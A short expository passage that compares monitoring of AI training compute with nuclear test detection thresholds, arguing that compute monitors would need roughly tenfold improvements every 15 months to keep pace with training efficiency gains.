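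No known physical law fixes how much computing a given AI capability needs. Monitors would therefore have to improve as fast as developers to keep the same margin. In 1958, the experts in Geneva hoped to recognize most underground explosions above about five kilotons. The stated threshold of the International Monitoring System (IMS) is now 500 tons, a tenfold improvement that took decades. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, monitors of AI training would need a tenfold improvement about every 15 months.
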